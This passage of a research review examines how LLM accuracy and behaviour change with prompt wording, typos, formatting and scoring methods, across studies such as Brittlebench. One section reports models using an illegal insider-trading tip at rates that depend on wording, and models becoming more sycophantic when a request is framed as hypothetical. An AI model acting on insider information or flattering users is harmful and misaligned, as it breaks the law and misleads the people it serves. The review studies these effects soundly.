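In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) used the benchmark to test a training method. They instruction-tuned base models and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B averaged 15.39, with a worst score of 1.44 and a best of 47.24. Mistral-7B-v0.3 averaged 12.62, with a worst score of 0.01 and a best of 43.62. Training the Llama model further on pairs of better and worse answers raised its average to 24.61 and its worst score to 4.83.

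These scores don't show that newer models are worse, because Fu and Barez used a different judge and did their own fine-tuning instead of using the developers' chat versions. Their fine-tuned Llama-2-13B averaged 13.24 on 40 of the requests, while the official chat version averaged 23.97 on the full set in the earlier study. In both studies, the worst scores were far below the average.

Their tables also suggest that small differences in the worst score mean little. Their own training method has a worst score on Llama-3-8B of 1.99 in the main comparison and 4.98 in a later table. They don't explain the difference, which is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

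Neither study covers a large commercial model from 2025 or 2026, so the benchmark's published scores are a poor guide to the assistants people use now.

### Can anyone spot a bad wording in advance?

If bad wordings had something in common, a chatbot could warn the user or quietly rephrase the request. Cao and colleagues looked for such a pattern by checking whether different models did badly on the same wordings and by examining the internal workings of each model.

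The models rarely shared the same worst wording. The two Gemma models did so on 13% of requests, compared with about 9% expected by chance, and the three Llama-2 models on 2%, compared with about 0.8% by chance. For all seven models, the rate was close to zero, but this is not very informative because chance agreement would happen only about once in 1.8 million requests.

Cao and colleagues used more of the data by ranking the eleven wordings of each request by score for each model. They then used Kendall's W to measure how closely the models' rankings agreed, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.238 across all seven models, which they describe as weak agreement. It was 0.443 within the Llama-2 family and 0.548 within Gemma, which would usually be labelled moderate and strong.

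Those labels are misleading here, because W depends on how many models there are. For $k$ models that rank the wordings at random, its expected value is $1/k$, so two unrelated models would average 0.5. Converting W to the average correlation between two models' rankings removes the problem:

$$\bar{r}=\frac{kW-1}{k-1}$$

| Models compared | Kendall's W | Expected by chance | Average correlation |
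|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 |
| Three Llama-2 models | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| Two Gemma models | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2, Gemma and Mistral at 7B | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.10 |

The agreement within Gemma is barely above chance, although it appears strong, and is no better than the agreement between 7B models from three different developers. Cao and colleagues attributed Gemma's higher value to there being only two sizes. A correlation of 0.11 means that if one wording beats another on one model, it also does better on a second model about 54% of the time, slightly below the 56% to 61% that Sclar and colleagues found for layouts.

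The requests most affected by wording also differed between models. Cao and colleagues called a request sensitive for a model if the gap between its best and worst scores exceeded a threshold, such as 50 points. On average across all pairs of models, fewer than 20% of the requests that were sensitive for at least one model were sensitive for both.

Next they looked inside each model for signs that a wording would score poorly. One candidate was perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to the model. Earlier research had linked low perplexity to better results. In the Llama-2 models, the correlation between perplexity and score was weak or absent for about 45% of requests. For the rest, it was positive about as often as negative. A related measure, based only on the least expected words in the prompt, predicted scores no better.

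They also trained a small neural network to pick the better of two wordings from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. The network's accuracy was close to 50% on both new wordings of familiar requests and new requests. The training data came from only 100 requests, so a larger study might still find a signal.

Finally, they showed each model two wordings and asked which would help it give the better answer, repeating the question with the order swapped in case the model favoured whichever came first. Choosing between its own best and worst wordings, Llama-2-7b-chat picked the better one 49.73% of the time, Llama-2-13b-chat 50.57%, ChatGPT 51.00% and Llama-2-70b-chat 58.92%. With about 100 such pairs, the standard error is around 5 points, so even Llama-2-70b-chat's result could be due to chance.

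The lack of reruns also affects these results. A wording may rank worst partly because it happened to draw a bad answer, which nobody could predict from the text. Noise can't be the only cause, because it wouldn't produce even the slight agreement between models. But it would weaken every correlation in this part of the study, so bad wordings may be more predictable than these results suggest.

Fu and Barez ran Llama-2-13b-chat on all 100 requests, scored the answers with a separate reward model, and took the hidden state at the prompt's last token halfway through the network. The score tended to drop more when the worst paraphrase's hidden state was further from the original request's, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The distance between these two hidden states was also larger than the typical distance between two paraphrases.

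The second comparison is not quite fair. GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases, so they may resemble each other more than any of them resembles the original. A better test would compare the worst paraphrase's distance from the original with that of the other nine. The correlation is across requests, so it helps predict which requests will show a large drop, but not which of the eleven wordings will cause it.

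### Words that mark stable requests

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that stable prompts have recognisable features. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote 12,000 complex instructions from a public dataset, ten times each. Two versions were plain paraphrases, two added irrelevant background, two changed the tone, two made the request vaguer, and two added typos and messy spacing. Qwen-plus answered the originals and the rewrites, 132,000 prompts in all, and Grok 4 Fast graded the answers from 1 to 100.

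For each instruction, Xie and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of its eleven scores. They picked out the 3,247 instructions with a high mean and a low standard deviation, and looked for words and short phrases that were more common there than in the other 8,753. Technical terms, such as "algorithm" and "protocol", stood out, as did explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". The heading of the chart listing these phrases describes the prompts as highly sensitive, while its caption describes them as highly robust. The heading is probably a mistake.

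This is compatible with the finding that bad wordings are unpredictable, because the two studies compare different things. Xie and colleagues compare one request with another. If a model writes good sorting code however the user asks for it, but uneven poems about rain, then "algorithm" will look like a stabilising word, perhaps only because the model is better at code. Cao and colleagues compare wordings of the same request, so the topic stays fixed.

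Cao and colleagues also did not test vocabulary, sentence length or grammar, because the models agreed so little about which wordings were bad. Neither study rules out the possibility that technical terms help within a single request. Xie and colleagues' data could be used to test this, since each instruction has several wordings with separate scores, but their analysis pools all eleven.

There are two other reasons to be careful with the size of their effects. A request with "roughly" or "if applicable" added may no longer ask for the same thing, yet the judge grades the answer against the original instruction. The judge also sees all eleven answers at once and is told to use the full scale and give different scores for even subtle differences. Two equally useful answers will therefore tend to get different scores, which raises the standard deviation.

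Xie and colleagues also describe a "scaling law" in which prompts with higher average scores are more stable. A straight line relating the standard deviation to the mean accounts for 70% of the variation. Much of this could be arithmetic, since occasional failures on a scale with a ceiling will always produce such a relationship. For example, if ten answers score 90 and an eleventh scores 30, that one failure lowers the mean from 90 to 84.5 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 17.

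The same arithmetic may explain why the standard deviation rose with performance in RobustAlpacaEval but fell with it in Xie and colleagues' results. Scores have the most room to vary near the middle of a scale. The RobustAlpacaEval averages lie between 15 and 31, so a better model scores closer to the middle, whereas a better result is further from it in the other study, where most averages are between 70 and 85.

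To test whether the features cause stability, Xie and colleagues built a program that adds technical terms and explicit directions to a prompt. They tried it on six kinds of task, with 2,000 samples each. For coding, the judge's mean score rose from 77.17 to 83.22 and the standard deviation fell from 12.96 to 7.73. For creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9.13 to 4.28, but the mean also fell, from 78.85 to 72.55. The 40.7% drop in "variance" that they highlight is a drop in the standard deviation of a different score, which measures how much the answers to coding tasks overlap with a reference text.

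The added text usually changes the request. In one example, the original prompt is "Write a python function to sort a list", and the improved version names a particular sorting method, QuickSort. Answers to the second prompt will resemble each other more because the user has ruled out other methods. This supports the familiar advice to say exactly what you want, but it doesn't show that a model will treat two equivalent wordings alike.

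### An explanation from calculus

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain why equivalent wordings produce different answers. They treat a language model as a mathematical function and ask how much its output changes when its input changes slightly.

A model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. The list at the last position after each layer is called a hidden state $h$. The final layer turns the hidden state it receives into a probability for every possible next token. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two wordings of a question, and let $y$ be the token for the correct answer, such as "B".

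The next step uses a Taylor expansion, a standard way to approximate a complicated function near a known point. A hiker who knows the slope underfoot can estimate the change in height over a short step by multiplying the slope by the length of the step. The same estimate for the model is

$$\log P(y\mid h_1)-\log P(y\mid h_0)\approx g\cdot(h_1-h_0)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which records how steeply the log probability of the answer changes as each number in $h_0$ changes. The right-hand side equals the length of $g$ times the distance between the hidden states times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A cosine is never larger than 1, so

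$$\left|\log\frac{P(y\mid h_1)}{P(y\mid h_0)}\right|\lesssim\|g\|\,\|h_1-h_0\|$$

The product on the right is an approximate upper limit on how much the wording can matter. If the gradient has length 0.05 and the hidden states are 40 apart, the limit is 2, so the wording can change the probability of the right answer by a factor of up to about 7.4. A model could keep the limit low by giving equivalent wordings nearly identical hidden states.

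Liu and Chu measured both quantities in eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70, so the limit rose through the network. They contrast this with an image classifier, which moved images of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They argue that language models don't group prompts by meaning, so the models have to learn each wording separately and learn some better than others.

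The change can be small even when its upper limit is high. If the step from $h_0$ to $h_1$ is perpendicular to the gradient, the estimated change is zero however long the step is, and most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The approximation also holds only for short steps, and a distance of 70 may be too long. Liu and Chu acknowledge that a first-order expansion may introduce errors in such a complex function.

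To test the role of distance, they ran the model on one wording, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the hidden state from another wording, and let it continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 at the halfway point and to 0.73 at three quarters. In terms of probability, the drop from 2.49 to 0.73 is a drop from a factor of 12 to a factor of 2.

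This result doesn't prove that distance causes sensitivity, though Liu and Chu take it as proof. Copying part of one computation into another is bound to bring the results closer, especially near the end. If they had copied the states at every position, the difference would have been exactly zero. The effect of wording has to pass through the hidden states, and the experiment confirms that it does.

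The account predicts that, for a given starting prompt, changes that move the hidden state further carry a greater risk of changing the answer. Liu and Chu found that typos usually moved it furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. They suggest that a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, while swapping a word for a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens intact. Their paraphrases replaced only one to three words, so the order might not hold for rewordings as thorough as those in RobustAlpacaEval.

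It is also unclear whether reordering a template moves the hidden state further than swapping in a synonym. According to the main text it does, but the results in an appendix show the opposite for every model.

Liu and Chu also found that models with a higher average limit tended to have a higher PromptSensiScore than others in the same series, but this is weak evidence because each series contains only two or three models. In most models, the template explained more of the variation in the raw score of the next token than the question did. A template can raise the raw scores of all four options together without changing their order, so this doesn't mean that templates decide the answer.

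Even if the account is right, a chatbot could not use it to spot a bad wording before answering. The distance between two hidden states isn't enough to determine which wording is better, since a large distance can just as easily mean a higher probability of the right answer as a lower one. The gradient would distinguish the two cases, but calculating it requires the correct answer.

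## How current models respond to typos, formatting and rewording

Brittlebench, a test by Romanou and colleagues, covers newer models than the RobustAlpacaEval studies did, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It takes questions with known right answers, alters each one in a controlled way, and compares a model's accuracy before and after. The figures here come from the study's October 2026 revision and differ from those in the March version.

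### What Brittlebench changes

Brittlebench changes prompts in four ways. Word-level changes introduce typos, drop small words such as "of", run words together, split them in two, or add stray spaces. Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the text. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. For paraphrases, GPT-4o rewrites the question with different words, with a different sentence structure, or freely.

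Some of the default settings add far more errors than most people make. One gives every word a 50% chance of getting a typo. Another inserts a run of up to ten spaces after about one character in ten, so a 200-character question ends up with about 20 gaps. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos for two large open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased, so a user who makes one typo should expect a much smaller loss than the headline figures.

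A change counts as preserving the meaning if the right answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. GPT-5 compared 2,400 altered questions with their originals and judged that 99.8% met this standard. The alterations were the four types that seemed most likely to damage the meaning: typos, deleted small words, merged words and split words. The five failures involved words that express the logic of a question, such as a split "greater than". Three human experts judged a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them in 94% of cases.

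The experts and GPT-5 saw each original question next to its altered version, which makes a garbled word easy to decipher, but the tested model sees only the altered version. A stricter check would give people the altered questions alone and measure whether they also score lower.

### The size of the drops

The main results cover six multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original questions, followed by the points it lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the six tests.

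| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
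| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

Every model lost at least six points to the worst word-level change. For Claude, the worst change was stray spaces, though extra spaces around punctuation lowered its score by only 0.19 points. Typos lowered it by 4.28 points and deleted small words by 4.56. The average loss across all six word-level changes was about 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5, so the table overstates the effect of a typical change.

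These are also scores for whole datasets, so they don't show how a model does on the unluckiest wording of each question.

The margins of error are wide because the study used only six tests. The 95% interval for the worst word-level drop is 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so the study doesn't establish that Claude handles damaged text better. Differences of about a point mean little; padding the questions with spaces, for example, raised Claude's accuracy by 1.46 points.

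GPT-5 lost at least 3.5 points under all twelve changes other than padding, including changes that hardly affected any other model, such as spaces around punctuation. Padding barely lowered its score. GPT-5 may really be sensitive to any change inside the text, or it may have scored unusually well on the original questions by chance. Rerunning the original questions would help show which, but Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once. They used minimal reasoning because many testers do the same to save computing power, and they note that GPT-5 might do better with more.

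Padding lowered open models' accuracy the most, and quotation marks were usually the most harmful kind. In prompts that also contained worked examples, quotation marks cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 33.13% to 10.67%. Guessing would score between 20% and 25% on most of these tests, so a model that scores much lower has probably failed to answer in the required form, which is a different fault from not knowing the answer.

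Real prompts can have several flaws at once. Romanou and colleagues made pairs of changes to MMLU prompts for Qwen3-8B, and some pairs cut accuracy by up to about 45%. The order of the changes also affected the result. The 45% drop is the worst outcome for one small model that was already unusually sensitive to quotation marks, so larger models might lose much less.

The drops were even bigger when models wrote code. On HumanEval, a test in which models complete short programs, word-level changes cut Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.56% to 1.83% and Qwen3-32B's from 37.20% to 0.92%. The models copied broken words such as "numbe r" from the prompt into their programs, which then failed to run. Spelling and spacing affect the meaning of code, so these word-level changes are a poor example of harmless ones.

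On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65.05% to 20.47%, but Llama-3.3-70B's only from 53.75% to 49.23%. Augmentation raised the Llama model's score to 65.58%.

By the brittleness score, prompt changes accounted for about half of the variance in results for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. Both figures include any random variation between runs.

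### Why paraphrases look harmless

Most models in the table lost about a point or less when GPT-4o rephrased the questions. The two Llama 3.1 models scored 1.8 to 3.2 points higher on all three sets of paraphrases than on the original questions. Rewording may still matter despite these results.

Romanou and colleagues are cautious about that reading. When rewording a question, a language model tends to replace unusual phrasing with standard phrasing, which may make the question easier. Models may also handle text written by other models particularly well. People don't tend to standardize phrasing in this way, and Romanou and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructions paraphrased by people consistently lowered scores.

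The idea that models prefer machine-written text doesn't fit GPT-5, though. Its performance dropped far more on GPT-4o's paraphrases than any other model's did, even though OpenAI made both GPT-5 and GPT-4o. If familiarity with the writer's style were the main factor, GPT-5 should have been among the least affected.

The result also depends on how much of the question changes. When Kostić and colleagues replaced words in MMLU with synonyms, including in the answer options, Llama-3.3-70B's score fell by 9.3 points. In Brittlebench, GPT-4o paraphrased the question, and the version with different words lowered the same model's score by 0.83 points on average. The studies used different rewriters and Brittlebench averages over six tests, but these differences are unlikely to fully explain a tenfold gap. Altered answer options, as in the Maslow question, are a likely cause.

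Kostić and colleagues found smaller effects where models wrote free-form answers. They used AMEGA, a set of clinical cases where a language model marks the answers out of 50 against medical guidelines. Replacing words in the prompts with synonyms lowered the scores of 19 of the 23 models by less than two marks, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.1. A long answer can earn most of its marks even if rewording the prompt changes a detail in it, whereas a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

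A model's average accuracy can change little even when many of its answers change. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, leaving the answer options unchanged. They tested 34 models, most of them open. On average, a model gave different answers across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the test. They took the model's most probable answer each time, so random sampling doesn't explain the variation.

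Lunardi and colleagues also describe a significant fall in accuracy. They built 1,000 versions of each test by picking a wording at random for every question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original test than on the middle half of these versions. But each score is an average over thousands of questions, so a model's scores on the versions are close together, and even a tiny drop can put the original score above the middle half. The result is therefore evidence that drops were common, but it doesn't measure their size.

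One possible reason for the drops is that models had seen the original questions in training. Lunardi and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing older tests with newer ones. On older tests, more models tended to score better on the original wording, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant, with only six tests to compare.

In 2025, Habba and colleagues published DOVE, a large dataset of model answers. It covers changes to the prompt's format and instructions but not typos or paraphrased questions, according to Romanou and colleagues' survey of the field. DOVE is therefore more useful to a developer choosing a prompt template than to one worried about how users write.

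*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports that models mostly tolerate synonyms but often fail when sentences are rearranged, which is almost the opposite of what Kostić and colleagues concluded. In one example, a 72-year-old smoker has a chronic cough and a barrel chest. The model correctly diagnoses chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original prompt, but switches to fluid in the lungs when the sentences are restructured.

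Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Alkaeed's rearranged prompts can also contain substituted phrases, so they don't isolate the effect of sentence structure. The synonym substitutions sometimes change the meaning, as when "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, becomes "stethoscope", the instrument. The study also tested old models, including GPT-3.5 and several small medical ones, so it is weak evidence about the systems doctors might use now.

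### Do rankings survive?

In Brittlebench, a single change to the prompts changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Any swap counts towards this figure, and Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B were less than two points apart before the change. Some close pairs would probably swap places if testers ran the same prompts twice.

Rank correlations show better how much the order of the models changed. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same. With six models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94, and moving one model three places gives 0.66. The average correlation was 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation and between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases, which amounts to a swap or two between neighbours. It was only 0.63 for padding with line breaks.

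Lunardi and colleagues found that model rankings changed little when prompts were paraphrased, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every test. They used a different formula, but their choice of models probably did more to keep the rankings stable. The 34 models ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, so most were too far apart for a shift of a few points to change their order. A buyer can trust a benchmark to separate strong models from weak ones, but the order of the top few, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing between, is much less certain.

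### When wording changes what a model does

All these tests measure whether a model's answers are right. Developers also test how a model behaves, for example whether it breaks the law under pressure, and wording can affect those results too.

In one such test, the model plays a trading agent at a struggling company and receives an illegal insider tip that could save the company. Testers wrote 36 variants with different names, wording or formatting and ran each one 300 times on seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to use the tip. The other four sometimes used it, and how often depended heavily on the variant. For Llama-3.3-70B, the highest and lowest rates were 88.7 percentage points apart.

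The full rewrites also changed minor facts, such as the size of the company's losses, so they aren't strictly equivalent. The cleanest comparison changes only the company's name. Llama-3.3-70B broke the law in 43.0% of runs when it worked for "Meridian Partners" and in 88.3% when it worked for "Phoenix Asset Management". With 300 runs, each rate has a standard error of less than three percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

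An informal project in mid-2026 ran a broader set of tests with far less data, covering honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The testers gave 14 models 26 variations of seven basic prompts. Most variations had no consistent effect, and more capable models weren't clearly steadier. But on the sycophancy prompts, rewording shifted almost every model's score by more than rerunning the original did.

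In that project, only presenting the request as hypothetical had a consistent effect. It made models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones, though a hypothetical request is arguably a different request. The testers ran each variation only four times per prompt, which is too few to measure a change in any one model's behaviour precisely. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard error could be as high as 25 percentage points.

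*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models newer than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, but measured their choices instead of their accuracy. In its scenes, a person or animal faces little danger while an object is about to be damaged, and the model must decide which to deal with first. For example, a healthy dog stands in five centimetres of clean water and somebody drops an e-book reader next to it. All four human raters chose the object every time, but the models often chose the person or animal.

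To check that the result didn't depend on their phrasing, Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite all 285 prompts. Two other models compared each rewrite with the original, and the team discarded any rewrite in which either model found a problem, leaving 262. The table shows how often four of the models chose the low-risk person or animal, with each model at its lowest reasoning setting.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
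|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69% | 11.74% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37% | 19.47% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.70% | 15.65% |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.63% | 73.00% |

The rewording produced no reliable shift for DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi, because the 95% interval for each model's change includes zero. The intervals are fairly wide, with GLM's running from a fall of 4.8 points to a rise of 9.1, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

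This doesn't contradict the insider-trading result, because Li and colleagues averaged over 262 prompts, where opposite shifts in different scenarios can cancel out, while the insider-trading test repeats one scenario hundreds of times. A tester can rely on an average over many scenarios to measure a model's general tendency, but a single scenario in a single wording can be badly misleading.

In Li and colleagues' test, individual choices were unstable even without rewording. When given the same original prompt four times, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 each switched between the two choices on about 35% of prompts, and MiniMax M3 did so on about 75%. A user who rephrased a question and got a different answer might wrongly blame the wording.

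### Do size and reasoning help?

Larger models usually lost fewer points in Brittlebench when prompts were changed. Averaged over the four kinds of change, the drop was 11.45 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.72 for Llama-3.1-70B. For Qwen3 it was 4.60 points at 4B, 6.63 at 8B and 3.57 at 32B. Qwen3-8B did worst of the three because it handled quotation marks poorly. On word-level changes alone, the Qwen3 losses shrank with each increase in size, but only from 9.27 points to 7.54.

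Romanou and colleagues stress that the commercial models remain sensitive too. Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest average drop, 2.58 points, while GPT-5's drop of 5.13 points was larger than the 4B Qwen model's. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of these models, so their results can't establish how size affects sensitivity.

In Kostić and colleagues' MMLU results, replacing words with synonyms lowered the scores of larger Gemma 3 models by more points, but by a similar share of their margin over guessing. The drop was 2.7 points at 1B, 5.7 at 4B, 8.7 at 12B and 9.5 at 27B. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and the 1B model started only 13.8 points above that, so it lost 20% of its margin. The 27B model lost 18%. The share is between 17% and 21% for all the Gemma 3 models from 1B upwards and the Llama 3 models from 3B upwards.

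The share would be this steady if the rewriting had spoiled about a fifth of the questions for every model, or if models of all sizes were equally sensitive to synonyms. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but they don't support the idea that larger models are more fragile.

The relationship between accuracy and consistency also depends on model size. Lunardi and colleagues found that among models above 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones gave the same answer across paraphrases more often (a correlation of 0.79), while among smaller models the more accurate ones did so less often (−0.51). The researchers suggest that weak models give consistent answers because they barely understand the questions, but can't fully explain why the most consistent ones are so often wrong.

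The negative correlation probably reflects a few models that couldn't do the task at all, so it shouldn't worry anyone choosing a competent small model. In the paper's accuracy table, the scores of four of the weakest models, from three different developers, match one another to two decimal places on each of the six tests, and all fall between 22% and 27%. That would happen if each of them picked the same option number every time, whatever the question or its wording.

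The results suggest that larger models are more likely to answer correctly however a user words the prompt, and that messy text usually reduces their accuracy somewhat less. None of the results suggests that size alone will remove this sensitivity.

Romanou and colleagues found that written-out reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly more resilient to typos, deleted small words and stray spaces, even though reasoning gives a model a chance to work out what a garbled question means. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points without reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). The 0.41-point difference between these drops is statistically significant because the analysis covers so many answers.

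The effect of reasoning on resilience looks even smaller when measured by error rates. Damaged text raised Claude's error rate from 8.00% to 10.79% without reasoning and from 6.98% to 9.36% with reasoning. Reasoning made Claude more accurate on both clean and damaged questions, but damaged text still raised its error rate by about a third.

The same three changes lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main test, nearly twice the 2.79-point drop in the reasoning analysis. The reasoning analysis leaves out questions where the software couldn't extract an answer, and it probably gives more weight to the tests with the most questions. Either could explain the gap. If the omitted questions explain it, part of the drop in the main test came from answers the software couldn't read.

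Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when changes to the question don't also make the reasoning worse. GPT-5 graded Claude's reasoning from 0 to 100 and gave grades about two points lower for altered questions. Claude's answers were also correct more often when its reasoning was graded higher. But GPT-5 had been given the correct answers, so it may have lowered grades for reasoning that led towards a wrong answer, which would link grades to accuracy even if the grades measured nothing else.

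Lunardi and colleagues tested reasoning on a wider range of mostly older models. Each model reasoned through every question five times, and its final answer was chosen by majority vote. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, while consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%. They report this only briefly, and many of the models couldn't reason reliably.

Newer models that can adjust how long they reason benefited more clearly from reasoning in Li and colleagues' test. With reasoning off, MiniMax M3 made the same choice all four times on only 25% of prompts, compared with 84% when it could decide how much to reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 65% to 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol was already at 92% and didn't improve. Part of the gain came from the models choosing the object more often, since a model that nearly always makes the same choice has fewer chances to give inconsistent answers. These figures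 are for repeats of identical prompts. Li and colleagues ran the reworded prompts only at the lowest reasoning settings, so their results don't show whether longer reasoning also makes a model more consistent when the wording changes.

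## How much of the variation comes from the scoring

Rewording a prompt can lower a model's score even if its answers are as good as before. The model often phrases its answers differently when the prompt changes, and many tests use software that recognises a correct answer in only one form. Some of the sensitivity to wording that studies report may therefore come from the scoring.

### How scoring can miss a correct answer

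NarrativeQA, a test of questions about books and film scripts, compares the model's answer with a reference answer word by word. Its F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that are in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, give the example of a question whose reference answer is "50 years". If one wording of the prompt leads the model to answer "50 years", the answer scores 1. If another leads to "Fifty years", one of the two words matches, so precision, recall and the score are all 0.5. A third might lead to "They were married for fifty years", which has a precision of 1/6, a recall of 1/2 and a score of 0.25. All three answers are correct, but the scores make the model look very sensitive to wording. The wrong answer "15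 years" would also score 0.5.

Multiple-choice tests often use log-likelihood scoring, in which software calculates how probable each option is as the next piece of text and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. The model doesn't write an answer. This works well if the prompt ends with "Response:" and the model would naturally continue with a letter. But one of Hua and colleagues' templates asks for an answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that follows the instruction will start with "I" instead of an option's letter.

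Suppose the right answer is B, and the software scores the answer by comparing how probable each option letter is as the first word after the prompt. The model might give "I" a probability of 0.98, "A" 0.003 and "B" 0.001, perhaps because "A" is also a common first word in English sentences. The software records A, although the model would have written "I have chosen option B".

The phrasing of the options can cause a similar problem when the software scores their full text. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes scoring each option by its most probable paraphrase, so that a correct option isn't penalized for awkward phrasing.

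A single badly designed template can account for most of the variance in a score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested three models on MMLU with several templates. Four templates gave average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and differences between templates made up 2.7% of the variance in the overall score. A fifth template left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the models' responses often exceeded the length limit. Counting those unfinished responses as wrong would have raised the templates' share of the variance to 70%.

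Whether the form of an answer matters depends on how the answer is used. A person can understand "Fifty years", but a company's program may expect a single letter. If a reworded prompt makes the model write a sentence instead, the low score reflects a real problem for that company, not an artefact of the scoring.

### The same tests with a different scorer

Hua and colleagues tested four small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. The multiple-choice templates differ in their instructions and in how they label the options. Some NarrativeQA templates also adopt a style, such as that of a game show or a spy briefing. All models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token.

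The team scored the results with conventional software and with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave the judge the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and used it to check whether the response matched the reference.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it was 0.5 points. An accuracy of 25% is no better than guessing, so the score on that template measured almost nothing of the model's ability to answer the questions.

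Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but this must be a mistake. Even if ten of the twelve scores were exactly in the middle of that range, the standard deviation would still be 3.5 points.

They also measured how closely the models' ranking under one template matched their ranking under another. The table shows the average rank correlation.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
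|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | none available | none available | 0.81 |

For the three multiple-choice tests, the first two columns of figures give the fair comparison, because both cover only the four open models. Adding the commercial models raises the correlation partly because they are much stronger and rarely swap places with the others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation among the open models was only 0.50 even with the judge. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers the correlation only to 0.8, so the order still changed considerably with the template.

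The MATH results show that automatic scoring can produce stable rankings. The software for that test simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's.

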